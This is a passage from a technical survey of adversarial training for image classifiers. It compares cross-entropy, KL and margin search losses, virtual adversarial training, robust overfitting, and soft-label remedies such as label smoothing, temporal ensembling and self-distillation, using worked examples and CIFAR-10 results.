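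*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a linear example with three classes. The clean input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. One classifier that fits the example has logits 0, x₂ − x₁ and x₂ + x₁. The highest cross-entropy within the limit, 0.97, comes from moving straight up to (0, −0.2), where both wrong logits are −0.2 and the first class still wins. A margin search instead finds the diagonal move by (0.57, 0.57), which gives a cross-entropy of only 0.92 but changes the prediction by raising the third logit to 0.13.

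### Why the KL search needs a random start

KL divergence has its minimum at p = q, so the clean image minimises the quantity the search is supposed to maximise. The gradient there is zero, so its sign is zero and a PGD step leaves the image unchanged. TRADES therefore adds a little noise before its first step, whereas a cross-entropy search can start from the clean image.

Since the gradient vanishes, the curvature of the divergence decides which small changes raise it fastest. Let r be the change to the input and ∇ the gradient with respect to the input. Expanding the logarithm of the altered prediction to second order gives

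KL ≈ −rᵀ Σ q_i ∇log q_i − ½ rᵀ (Σ q_i ∇²log q_i) r

In the first sum, q_i ∇log q_i is just ∇q_i. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero and the first term disappears. For the second sum, the quotient rule gives

∇²log q_i = ∇²q_i / q_i − ∇log q_i (∇log q_i)ᵀ

Multiplying by q_i and summing removes the ∇²q_i part for the same reason. What remains is

KL ≈ ½ rᵀHr, with H = Σ q_i ∇log q_i (∇log q_i)ᵀ

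H is the Hessian of the divergence at r = 0 and also the Fisher information matrix. In statistics, that matrix measures how sharply a distribution responds to its parameters; here the pixels take the place of the parameters. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* and show that for a softmax classifier H is the covariance, under q, of the gradients of the logits. With two classes and a logit w·x + b, H reduces to q(1 − q)wwᵀ. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.09 at q = 0.9 and 0.0099 at q = 0.99, so the divergence is very flat around images that the model classifies confidently.

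H has no negative eigenvalues, so the best r lies on the edge of the allowed set, as Suzuki and Sato (2020) point out in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*. If the Euclidean length of r is limited to ε, the best r under this approximation is the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue λ, scaled to length ε. It produces a divergence of about ½ε²λ.

### Virtual adversarial training

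This search is four years older than TRADES. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) used it in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* to help classifiers generalise from few labels, not to withstand attacks. Their method adds a label-free term to the usual loss, the KL divergence between the clean prediction and the prediction at the worst r. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) describe the clean prediction as a "virtual" label that replaces the unknown one.

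A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so H has more than nine million entries. Virtual adversarial training finds the leading eigenvector without ever building the matrix, by power iteration:

1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at r = ξd, where ξ is a small number. The gradient at r = 0 is zero, so this one is approximately ξHd.
3. Rescale the result to length 1 and use it as the new d. Repeat step 2 if necessary.
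4. Return εd.

Each multiplication by H stretches d most along the leading eigenvector. For example, if the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, d = (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.95, 0.32) after one round of multiplying and rescaling to unit length, and (0.997, 0.083) after two. Miyato and colleagues found that one round was enough on real data, so a training step takes at most three forward and backward passes. They also hold the clean prediction fixed during the weight update because this generalised better in their tests.

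Kim, Choi and Kim (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Virtual Adversarial Training*, found that an epoch of virtual adversarial training on CIFAR-10 took 1.37 times as long as an epoch of ordinary supervised training. They list its test accuracy with 4,000 labelled images as 85.13%. Suzuki and Sato applied the same iteration to shifts, warps and colour changes. The derivation still holds if the image varies smoothly with the transformation's parameters and some parameter setting leaves the image unchanged, because the divergence has its minimum at that setting.

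### Two directions with the same quadratic score

If r is an eigenvector of H, so is −r, and ½ rᵀHr is the same for both. The real divergence usually differs between r and −r. Take a binary logistic classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 (a logit of about 2.2), and suppose the attacker can change the logit by 1.

| Move | Probability of the correct class | Cross-entropy to the label | KL from the clean prediction | Quadratic form |
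|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| Towards the boundary | 0.768 | 0.264 | 0.059 | 0.045 |
| Away from the boundary | 0.961 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.045 |

Kim and colleagues prove that for small changes to a logistic model, moving towards the boundary always gives a larger divergence than moving the same distance away from it. The difference comes from the third-order term and is approximately ⅓q(1 − q)(2q − 1)s³, where s is the size of the logit change and q is the probability of the predicted class. Here the formula gives 0.024, which agrees with the table.

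A KL search can still end with an image that is easier to classify than the original. Its gradient on the logit is p − q, which is positive when p exceeds 0.9, so if the random start raises the probability even slightly, every later step raises it further. The search then finishes at a divergence of 0.035. In this linear model, that happens for half of all random starts. Power iteration has the same weakness because H has no negative eigenvalues, so multiplying by H leaves d on the side where it began. The cross-entropy gradient is p − 1, which is always negative, so a cross-entropy search moves toward the boundary from any start.

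To fix this, Kim and colleagues evaluate the divergence at both r and −r and keep the larger. This works for a linear model but not always for a deep network, whose probabilities can fluctuate around an image, so the direction with the larger divergence may still point away from the boundary. They generated images of handwritten digits by moving along the KL direction. The results still looked like the original digits when the classifier was trained without the virtual adversarial term, but looked like mixtures of two digits, as expected near a boundary, when it was trained with the term. A KL search therefore works better on a model that is already fairly smooth. A cross-entropy search can also get stuck in a deep network, but its first small step always lowers the probability of the correct class.

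### When the clean prediction is already wrong

Now suppose the second class is correct, so the model gives a probability of 0.9 to a wrong answer. The cross-entropy search worsens the mistake by raising that probability to 0.961. The KL search lowers it to 0.768, where the KL divergence is larger than at 0.961, so the correct class gains probability. The "worst-case" image is then less adversarial than the clean one. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) draws the same distinction, noting that TRADES generates the image whose prediction differs most from the clean prediction, which need not be the most adversarial image.

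The weight update can make the problem worse. The KL term in TRADES has gradient p − q on the altered image's logit. After the KL search, the gradient is 0.768 − 0.9 = −0.13, so the update raises the wrong logit again and undoes the improvement. After the cross-entropy search, it is 0.961 − 0.9 = +0.06, so the update lowers the wrong logit. Both updates move p towards the same wrong target, but this helps after a label-based search because that search has pushed p above the target.

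### Ablations that change only the search

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, combined three search losses with two outer losses. They trained WRN-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 using ten PGD steps at the 8/255 limit, then repeated the experiment with 500,000 extra images. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Strong attacks" means two PGD variants from AutoAttack, followed by an attack that applies the margin loss to each wrong class in turn.

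| Outer loss | Search loss | Clean | 40-step margin PGD | Strong attacks | Strong attacks, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry-style | Cross-entropy | 84.85 | 53.87 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
| Madry-style | KL | 88.21 | 50.67 | 48.53 | 56.89 |
| Madry-style | Margin | 85.12 | 54.72 | 48.79 | 55.18 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01 | 54.19 | 52.76 | 58.98 |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74 | 53.85 | 51.91 | 59.45 |
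| TRADES | Margin | 81.60 | 54.47 | 51.28 | 57.82 |

Under the Madry-style outer loss, switching the search from cross-entropy to KL lowers robust accuracy by 2.3 points and raises clean accuracy by 3.4 points. This fits the logistic example, because some of the images a KL search finds are not very adversarial with respect to the label, so training on them resembles training on clean images.

With the TRADES outer loss, cross-entropy is ahead by 0.85 points without extra images and behind by 0.47 points with them. Ten repeats of the Madry-style baseline had a standard deviation of about 0.25 points in both settings, so the 0.85-point lead is probably real, but the 0.47-point deficit could be noise. Danskin's theorem does not cover using a different loss for the search than for the update, but doing so evidently did no harm.

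The margin search does worst in three of the four comparisons under strong attacks, although it maximises the attacker's actual objective. With the Madry-style outer loss, models trained with it score best under margin PGD but lose 5.9 points under the strong attacks, or 6.35 with extra images. Gowal and colleagues interpret this as gradient masking, meaning that the networks learned to defeat the particular search used in training. The TRADES outer loss reduced the effect.

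Later comparisons rarely isolate the search so cleanly. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), replacing KL divergence with squared error in TRADES raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and its AutoAttack accuracy from 49.14% to 49.44%, averaged over five runs. But the replacement changed the whole training objective, and the starting learning rate also differed, so these gains are little evidence of the search's effect.

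### Maximising cross-entropy and KL divergence together

Wei and colleagues start from what they call pseudo-attacks, changes that raise the loss without altering the predicted class. To avoid them, their search maximises a sum,

CE(label, p) + KL(q||p)

and the weight update then applies ordinary cross-entropy to the clean and altered images together. With q fixed, the sum equals

2·CE((label + q)/2, p) − H(q)

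where H(q) is the entropy of the clean prediction. The hybrid is therefore a cross-entropy search against a soft label halfway between the one-hot label and the clean prediction. For q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), that soft label is (0.85, 0.1, 0.05).

At the clean image, the KL part of the mixture contributes nothing, so the search begins exactly as a cross-entropy search would. In the logistic example, the gradient is 2p − 1.9, which stays negative until p exceeds 0.95, so a small random start cannot send the search in the wrong direction. With only two classes and signed steps, the search would produce the same image as plain cross-entropy. The KL term can change the result only when there are several wrong classes. It also does not rule out pseudo-attacks, since the KL maximum of 0.059 in the logistic example leaves the predicted class unchanged.

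Wei and colleagues report these results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Search loss | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (Madry-style) | 78.87 | 62.37 |
| KL (TRADES) | 80.72 | 64.93 |
| Cross-entropy plus KL | 81.90 | 70.15 |

The gain is 7.8 points over cross-entropy and 5.2 over KL. Training used the usual limit of 8/255, but AutoAttack measured robust accuracy at a Euclidean limit of 0.5. Gowal and colleagues had reached 74.50% at that Euclidean limit in 2020, with a much larger network trained for it. The KL row is also the complete TRADES method, so it differs in its outer loss as well as its search.

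Wei and colleagues' sensitivity test casts more doubt on the explanation. They varied the weight on the KL term from 0.1 to 2 and found only mild changes in accuracy. At a weight of 0.1, the equivalent soft label is 91% one-hot, so the search is close to plain cross-entropy. If accuracy hardly falls there, the KL term cannot account for most of a 7.8-point gain. Something else in the recipe may matter more, for instance the lack of a projection step in the published pseudocode, which could let the altered images exceed the intended limit. Gowal and colleagues found that widening the limit alone in Madry-style training, from 8/255 to 9.6/255, raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 51.81%.

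A second method in the same paper steps directly along the leading eigenvector of H. It computes one gradient per class and finds the eigenvector from a matrix with one row and one column per class (10 by 10 for CIFAR-10). It then moves each pixel by ε in the direction given by the sign of that pixel's entry in the eigenvector. The method reached 70.47% on ResNet-18, slightly more than the hybrid, but did worse than the hybrid on Tiny-ImageNet (23.20% against 24.30%). Wei and colleagues suggest that the eigenvector is harder to estimate with Tiny-ImageNet's 200 classes. The pseudocode has no step for choosing between the eigenvector and its negative, so some of the steps presumably lead away from the boundary. Either this does little harm in a ten-class network or the test was too mild to show the harm.

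A mixture of losses can also include the margin. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems improve machine-learning methods, GPT-5.4 wrote an adversarial trainer whose search maximises cross-entropy plus a margin term.

### Labels, unlabelled images and cost

For labelled images, cross-entropy is the safest choice. It needs no special starting point, it moves the search towards the decision boundary, and it gave the best robust accuracy without extra data in Gowal and colleagues' comparison, even with the TRADES outer loss. A hybrid loss keeps these advantages, but nobody has yet shown that changing the search alone improves results at the standard perturbation limit. The margin loss is better for testing a model than for training one.

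The case for KL is strongest when labels are missing or unreliable, because the KL search doesn't need them and the cross-entropy search does. Gowal and colleagues labeled their extra images with a separate, non-robust classifier, and the KL search did better than cross-entropy only in this setting. Wrong labels may have misdirected the cross-entropy search, although the KL search's advantage was small. The drawbacks of KL are its two-sided maximum and the risk that a model overfits to the KL search itself.

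The choice of loss barely affects the amount of computation, because a PGD step takes the same amount whichever loss it maximizes, and the TRADES loss already includes the clean prediction that KL requires. The number of steps matters far more. Ten PGD steps and a weight update need eleven forward and backward passes, while virtual adversarial training needs at most three. But Gowal and colleagues warn that fewer than seven steps often produce gradient masking unless the training takes special care, so the shorter search in virtual adversarial training suits learning from unlabelled data better than defending against attacks. The eigenvector method needs a backward pass for every class, which takes about as much computation as ten PGD steps on CIFAR-10 and 200 on Tiny-ImageNet.

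## Making soft labels by smoothing and from past predictions

An allowed change to an image should not alter its true class, but it may alter how confident a classifier should be. If the network already assigns a small probability to "dog" for a photograph of a cat, the search increases that probability, yet the label still puts probability 1 on "cat". The network may be able to fit such a label only by memorising the image. Several research groups blame this memorisation for robust overfitting and soften the labels to prevent it.

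### Robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting in 2020. According to *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, they found that robust accuracy on the test set starts to fall shortly after the first learning rate cut and keeps falling as training continues. Penalties on large weights and extra data augmentation did no better than early stopping, which keeps the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy.

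In the memorisation paper, Dong, Xu and colleagues reproduced the effect with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), dividing the learning rate by ten after epochs 100 and 150. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.74% at the best checkpoint to 41.84% at the final one. Clean accuracy rose from 83.75% to 84.82% over the same period, so anyone who monitored only clean accuracy would have missed the drop in robust accuracy.

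Early stopping recovers these six points with almost no extra effort, so it is fairer to compare methods at their best checkpoints. A method that only prevents the decline will look far better at the final checkpoint but no better at the best one. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out a drawback of early stopping in *Soften to Defend*, which is that the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy often differs from the one with the best clean accuracy.

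### The label-noise explanation

Dong and colleagues tested how much a network can memorise by replacing every CIFAR-10 training label with a random class. These labels are unrelated to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising each image. With a WRN-28-10 and ten PGD steps, Madry-style training failed to converge, but TRADES at β = 6 reached nearly 100% training accuracy.

TRADES fits the random labels, apparently because it can fit the clean images first. During its first 25 epochs, accuracy on clean training images rose while accuracy on altered ones did not. Madry-style training has to fit altered images from the start, and its gradients change abruptly as the weights move. When Dong and colleagues began Madry-style training with the clean loss and gradually shifted the weight to the adversarial loss, it also fitted the random labels. Networks of this size therefore have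 enough capacity to memorise altered images with random labels.

Dong and colleagues argue that one-hot labels are also unsuitable for part of the ordinary training set, because some images lie close to the decision boundary and the network should classify their worst-case versions with low confidence. They do not claim that the original labels are wrong. After the learning rate falls, the network memorises the overconfident labels and loses robustness on new images.

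In support, they report that robust overfitting did not occur when the perturbation limit was small, and that two networks trained from different random seeds largely agreed on which images were hard. The Kendall rank correlation between the two networks' adversarial losses was 0.85, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Both observations fit the explanation, but neither proves it, because a smaller limit makes the whole task easier, and agreement about which images are hard does not show that their labels are too confident.

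Yu and colleagues compare adversarial training with ordinary training on mislabelled data. In ordinary training, the size of the gradient can fall to zero when the labels are correct, but it grows late in training when many labels are wrong, as the network starts to fit the wrong ones. In Madry-style adversarial training, they found that the gradient stayed nearly the same size until the learning rate fell, then grew irregularly while the gap between training and test robustness widened. This resemblance suggests that the network may be fitting wrong labels here too, although a growing gradient could have other causes.

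### Which images the network memorises

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. When the learning rate fell at epoch 100, robust accuracy began to rise on the 10,000 hardest training images and to fall on the test set. Accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images hardly changed.

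Lee and colleagues then removed images from the training set and tested the resulting networks with Adaptive Auto Attack, a strong attack that adapts its random starting points.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

The network became more robust when trained without a fifth of its data, though its clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images, and robust accuracy stayed about the same as with the correct labels. Randomizing the labels of the 5,000 easiest images instead lowered robust accuracy. The correct labels of the hardest images therefore seem to add almost nothing to robustness.

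In a third result, networks reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when these were in the training set and 0% when they were not. Lee and colleagues chose these images because networks tend to get them wrong. This weakens the result, because the selection partly explains the very low score on unseen images.

An attack also increases the difficulty of hard images more than that of easy ones. Lee and colleagues prove a version of this for a logistic classifier. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 1 for a hard image and 4 for an easy one, and the attacker can lower either by 1. The size of the gradient on the logit is one minus the probability of the correct class. The attack increases it from 0.27 to 0.50 for the hard image, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 for the easy one. Adversarial training therefore concentrates its updates on the images with the most doubtful labels.

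Removing hard images improved robust accuracy until Lee and colleagues had removed about 20% of the training set. Accuracy then started to fall, and the turning point depended on the perturbation limit. Softer labels are a less crude remedy because they keep the images while weakening the incentive to memorise them.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing is the simplest way to soften a label. It takes a share r of the probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes:

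q = (1 − r) · one-hot label + r/K

With ten classes and r = 0.1, the correct class gets 0.91 and every other class 0.01. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. At r = 0.5, this gap falls to about 2.4.

In experiments by Dong and colleagues, smoothing raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.74% to 49.02% at the best checkpoint and from 41.84% to 44.39% at the final one. Robust accuracy still fell by 4.6 points late in training, so smoothing reduced robust overfitting only slightly. Lee and colleagues found even less benefit. On CIFAR-10, smoothing changed robust accuracy from 51.80% to 51.99% for Madry-style training and from 54.08% to 54.02% for TRADES.

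Smoothing ignores what an image looks like and how hard it is to classify. A cat's label gives as much probability to "truck" as to "dog", and smoothing softens the label of a clear photograph as much as that of an ambiguous one. Too much smoothing also blurs the differences between classes and can produce gradient masking, which weakens attacks without making the model more robust. This seems to have happened in Lee and colleagues' results on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Smoothing raised accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 66.20%, but under the stronger attack only from 35.20% to 38.44%.

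Lee and colleagues therefore adjust the smoothing to each image. Their method, difficulty-proportional label smoothing, counts misclassifications of the clean images until epoch 90, ten epochs before the learning rate falls. It rescales the counts to a difficulty s between 0 and 1 and sets the probability of the correct class to

q_y = 1 − (1 − λ)s

The easiest image keeps its one-hot label, and the hardest gets a weight of λ on the correct class. The other classes share the remainder equally. If λ is 0.6, for example, an image of difficulty 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8 on the correct class.

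This method used the same average amount of smoothing as the uniform version but raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.80% to 54.03% for Madry-style training and from 54.08% to 55.19% for TRADES. Clean accuracy fell by 0.06 and 0.30 points, respectively. How the smoothing is distributed evidently matters more than the total amount. The new labels still give all wrong classes the same probability, and on SVHN the Madry-style version scored 76.53% under PGD but 42.01% under the stronger attack, an even wider gap than with uniform smoothing.

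Less memorisation of hard images probably explains only part of the gain. At a perturbation limit of 2/255, removing hard images lowered the robust accuracy of Madry-style training from 83.04% to 82.70%, so those images were no longer reducing robustness. Difficulty-proportional smoothing still raised robust accuracy to 84.51%.

### Label smoothing as an attack on the label

Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, derive smoothing differently, by letting an adversary alter the label as well as the image. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the label entry q_k is −log p_k, which is largest for the class the model considers least likely. An adversary that can move a total probability of ε_y away from the correct class therefore raises the loss most by giving it to unlikely classes.

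Write v_k for −log p_k, v̄ for its average over the n − 1 wrong classes, and v_min for its value at the most probable wrong class. Wang and Zhang give each wrong class

q_k = ε_y/(n − 1) · (v_k − v_min + γ)/(v̄ − v_min + γ)

where γ is a small constant such as 0.01. The correct class keeps 1 − ε_y. If the model considers all wrong classes equally likely, the fraction on the right equals 1 and each class gets ε_y/(n − 1), which is ordinary label smoothing.

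For a prediction of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with the first class correct and ε_y = 0.1, the formula gives the label (0.9, 0.002, 0.098). Nearly all of the probability removed from the correct class goes to the third class, which has the lowest predicted probability. A label meant to express that an altered cat resembles a dog would give more of it to the likelier wrong class. So if adversarial labels help, it cannot be because they describe the image better. Wang and Zhang's rationale is that these labels keep the gradients small.

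They tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with a fast form of training that takes one attack step towards the most probable wrong class. Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD was 43.4% with one-hot labels, 53.3% with label smoothing at ε_y = 0.5, and 55.3% with adversarial labels, so plain smoothing provided most of the gain. Clean accuracy did not fall.

These figures predate AutoAttack and may be unreliable. Networks that Wang and Zhang trained at a limit of 4/255 scored 60.3% when tested at 8/255 under 200 steps of a margin attack, while networks trained at 8/255 scored 53.6%. Training against smaller changes should not normally give better protection against larger ones. Gradient masking is an obvious possible explanation, since the smoothed version removes half of the label's probability.

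A related method gives the probability to the class that the attack aims at. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, pick a random target class, move the image towards it, and use the label

q = (1 − ε) · true label + ε · target label

Here ε is the size of the perturbation when pixel values range from 0 to 1, so a change of 8/255 moves about 3% of the probability. This label at least reflects the direction in which the image has moved, but a network's confidence should not necessarily fall in proportion to the pixel change.

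### Averaging past predictions

A network's own predictions carry information that uniform smoothing lacks, such as which classes an image resembles. A single prediction is noisy, however, and late in training it may already reflect memorised labels. Temporal ensembling, a technique from learning with few labels, averages the predictions over many epochs. Dong and colleagues applied it to adversarial training. After each epoch they update a stored distribution for every training image:

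stored prediction ← η · stored prediction + (1 − η) · current clean prediction

With η = 0.9, a prediction's influence halves in six or seven epochs. The loss on an altered image is then

cross-entropy to the one-hot label + w · (squared distance between the altered prediction and the stored one)

Both the search and the weight update use this sum. Dong and colleagues raise w gradually to 30, so the label dominates early in training and the stored prediction dominates later.

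In a two-class example with a weight of 30 and a stored probability of 0.7 for the correct class, the loss is lowest when the altered prediction gives that class a probability of 0.712. The weight is so strong that the one-hot label moves the optimum by only about one percentage point. The label still has some influence over time, because the stored average follows the network and the label can keep raising both.

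By the same arithmetic, if the stored probability is 0.2, the best altered prediction is only 0.235, so the loss keeps the network close to its earlier mistake. A gradual increase in w reduces this risk because the network has time to learn from the labels before its past predictions have a strong influence.

Self-adaptive training, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2020, also averages past predictions but uses the result as the label itself:

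target ← α · target + (1 − α) · current prediction

The target starts as the one-hot label. At α = 0.9, the original label's share of the target falls to 35% after ten updates. The method also weights each image's loss according to the confidence of the predictions. It has no separate term that preserves the true label's influence, so if the model keeps making the same wrong prediction, that prediction can eventually replace the label.

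Dong and colleagues compared these methods on the ResNet-18, choosing the best checkpoint by test accuracy under ten steps of PGD.

| Method | Clean, best (%) | Clean, final (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry-style training | 83.75 | 84.82 | 47.74 | 41.84 |
| Label smoothing | 82.68 | 85.16 | 49.02 | 44.39 |
| Self-adaptive training | 82.81 | 81.86 | 50.21 | 49.73 |
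| Temporal ensembling | 82.35 | 82.79 | 50.59 | 49.62 |

At the final checkpoint, both averaging methods beat Madry-style training by almost eight points. At the best checkpoint, they lead by two to three points, and their clean accuracy is about one point lower. Early stopping alone therefore provides most of the eight-point gain. The remaining gain is larger than that from uniform smoothing, which supports the idea that the content of the soft label matters.

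TRADES has less to gain from temporal ensembling on CIFAR-100, since its AutoAttack accuracy falls by only 1.2 points after the best checkpoint. The drop may be small because TRADES already uses a soft target, the model's prediction on the clean input. Temporal ensembling raised AutoAttack accuracy from 24.61% to 25.27% at the best checkpoint and from 23.40% to 24.55% at the final one.

Yu and colleagues combine the label with an average that includes predictions on altered images. Their self-guided label refinement, a form of self-guided label smoothing, uses

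q = r · average + (1 − r) · one-hot label

where each update of the average adds a mixture of the current clean and altered predictions. The average is essential here. Suppose the method used only the current altered prediction p and treated it as a constant. The gradient on the logits would be

p − (r·p + (1 − r) · one-hot label) = (1 − r)(p − one-hot label)

This is the ordinary one-hot gradient multiplied by 1 − r, so the "soft label" would only slow learning. Past predictions and predictions on clean inputs add information to the target that the current prediction on the altered input lacks. Yu and colleagues favour past predictions because the network grows more confident in its wrong answers as training continues, and its predictions from mid-training are better calibrated. They report robust accuracy of up to 56.4% and a generalisation gap as small as 0.4%.

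### Averaging past weights

Another option is to average the network's weights and let the averaged copy make the predictions. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, adapted this "mean teacher" from learning with few labels. (They are a different team from the one behind TRADES.) The copy's weights follow those of the network in training:

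θ_teacher ← η · θ_teacher + (1 − η) · θ_student

The student's loss is the cross-entropy with the one-hot label plus λ times the squared distance between its prediction on the altered input and the teacher's prediction on the clean input. Zhang and colleagues use η = 0.999 and λ = 30.

With 391 weight updates per epoch, a past version of the student loses half its influence in less than two epochs, so this teacher averages over a shorter period than temporal ensembling does. It needs an extra forward pass for every batch, but it can predict on the same crop of the image as the student, whereas a stored prediction comes from an earlier crop. The copy needs no separate training.

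On a ResNet-18, the mean teacher raised the best AutoAttack accuracy of Madry-style training from 46.96% to 50.75% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged (83.62% against 83.56%). It raised the best AutoAttack accuracy of TRADES from 49.57% to 51.16%. Temporal ensembling did almost as well with Madry-style training, reaching 50.30% in the same tests. Zhang and colleagues also report that, at the final checkpoint, the mean teacher reduced the gap between training and test accuracy under ten-step PGD from 42.05 to 17.41 points for Madry-style training and from 26.17 to 15.50 points for TRADES.

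Most of the reduction in the gap comes from the consistency loss rather than from weight averaging. Zhang and colleagues found almost the same gap in the averaged teacher and in a student trained without averaging. The teacher was clearly more robust just after the learning rate fell, but the student had nearly caught up by the end of training.

The starting epoch of the consistency loss matters more. Zhang and colleagues normally introduce the loss at epoch 100, when the learning rate first falls, and then raise its weight gradually. Starting at epoch 1 instead lowered clean accuracy from 83.56% to 79.46% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.75% to 49.63%, although it reduced the train–test gap further. Early in training, the teacher passes its errors to the student, whose weights then become part of the next teacher. A small train–test gap is therefore not enough, because a network can also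 narrow the gap by doing worse on the training set.

### Annealing self-distillation rectification

Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, also use an averaged copy of the network, but they build its prediction into the label instead of adding a second loss term. Their starting point is that robust networks are less confident when they are likely to be wrong and change their predictions less under attack. They construct the label for an image x with correct class y in four steps:

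1. Compute the teacher's prediction P on the clean image at temperature τ.
2. Measure d, the teacher's highest class probability minus its probability for y. If the teacher is right, d is zero.
3. Set λ_x = λ − d, limited to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Use λ_x · P + (1 − λ_x) · one-hot label as the target for both the search and the weight update.

The temperature τ and the mixing weight λ follow cosine schedules. After a fraction t of training, a value that moves from a to b equals b + (a − b)(1 + cos πt)/2, so it changes most slowly at the start and end of training. On CIFAR-10, τ falls from 2.5 to 2 and λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95. On CIFAR-100, τ falls from 1.5 to 1. The high initial temperature flattens the teacher's early, unreliable predictions, and the rising λ gives the teacher more influence as it improves.

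The two schedules have opposite effects on the softness of the label. For a fixed teacher prediction of (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) at τ = 1, the target starts at about (0.73, 0.15, 0.12) and ends at (0.70, 0.17, 0.14). The schedules mainly change how much of the target comes from the teacher, while its overall confidence stays nearly the same.

Step 3 keeps the correct class the most probable in the target when the teacher is wrong. Suppose the teacher predicts (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) for an image of the first class, and λ is 0.95. Without the adjustment, the target would be (0.335, 0.57, 0.095), which would train the network to predict the second class. With the adjustment, d is 0.3, λ_x falls to 0.65, and the target becomes (0.545, 0.39, 0.065).

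Whatever the teacher predicts, this rule prevents the worst effect of early errors, a label that favours the wrong class. The correct class gets at least as much probability in the label as the teacher's top choice if 1 − λ_x ≥ λ_x · d, which means λ_x ≤ 1/(1 + d). This always holds because λ is at most 1, so λ_x is at most 1 − d, and (1 − d)(1 + d) = 1 − d² never exceeds 1. The teacher can still give too much probability to an implausible class ranked below its top choice.

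Wu and colleagues report these AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18:

| Dataset and method | Best, one-hot (%) | Best, rectified (%) | Final, one-hot (%) | Final, rectified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Madry-style | 48.81 | 50.38 | 43.19 | 47.18 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 50.10 | 51.02 | 48.17 | 50.40 |
| CIFAR-100, Madry-style | 24.95 | 26.87 | 19.66 | 24.23 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 24.71 | 26.42 | 23.78 | 25.15 |

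The gains are 0.9 to 1.9 points at the best checkpoint and 1.4 to 4.6 points at the final one. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint changed by less than half a point in all four cases. With Madry-style training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy still fell by 3.2 points after its peak, compared with about one point for temporal ensembling in Dong and colleagues' experiments. Always giving the true class the highest probability may preserve more of the original incentive to memorise.

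The labels add less when the baseline is the averaged copy of the network that the method already maintains, since that copy is itself more robust than the student. Averaging the weights without changing the labels gave 49.93% on the ResNet-18 and 53.97% on the larger WRN-34-10. Adding rectified labels raised these to 50.85% and 54.10%, gains of about 0.9 and 0.1 points. Wu and colleagues did not tune the schedules for the larger network, which may explain part of the difference. They also note that the best temperature and mixing weight depend on the dataset, and that poor choices limit the gains.

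### Soft labels and the smoothness of the loss

Soft labels can also make the adversarial loss easier to minimise. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, study its Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the loss can change for a given change in the weights. They assume that when the weights move a distance D, each logit changes by at most L·D. Each log-probability then changes by at most 2L·D, and they show that the constant for the adversarial loss is

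2L · Σ q_i, summed over the classes whose probability rises

This sum can reach 1 with a one-hot label but not with a soft label that gives every class some probability, because the predicted probabilities add up to 1 and so cannot all rise together. Zhong and colleagues conclude that a soft label's constant is never larger than a one-hot label's and can be smaller.

The formula also bounds the benefit. At least one class must be missing from the sum, so in the worst case the constant falls only by the smallest entry of the soft label. With ten classes, that reduction is at most 10%, and for label smoothing with r = 0.1 it is 1%.

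Zhong and colleagues apply the theorem to sparse attacks, which can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. Good sparse attacks need many search steps, so training against them is slow. Training with a single step is faster but can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists the one-step attack but not stronger ones. On CIFAR-10, when the attacker could change 20 pixels, one-step training gave 0.0% robust accuracy under a strong ensemble of sparse attacks, compared with 36.2% for 20-step training.

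They then added the soft labels of self-adaptive training to several one-step methods:

| One-step method | Robust accuracy (%) | With self-adaptive training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on altered images | 0.0 | 29.3 |
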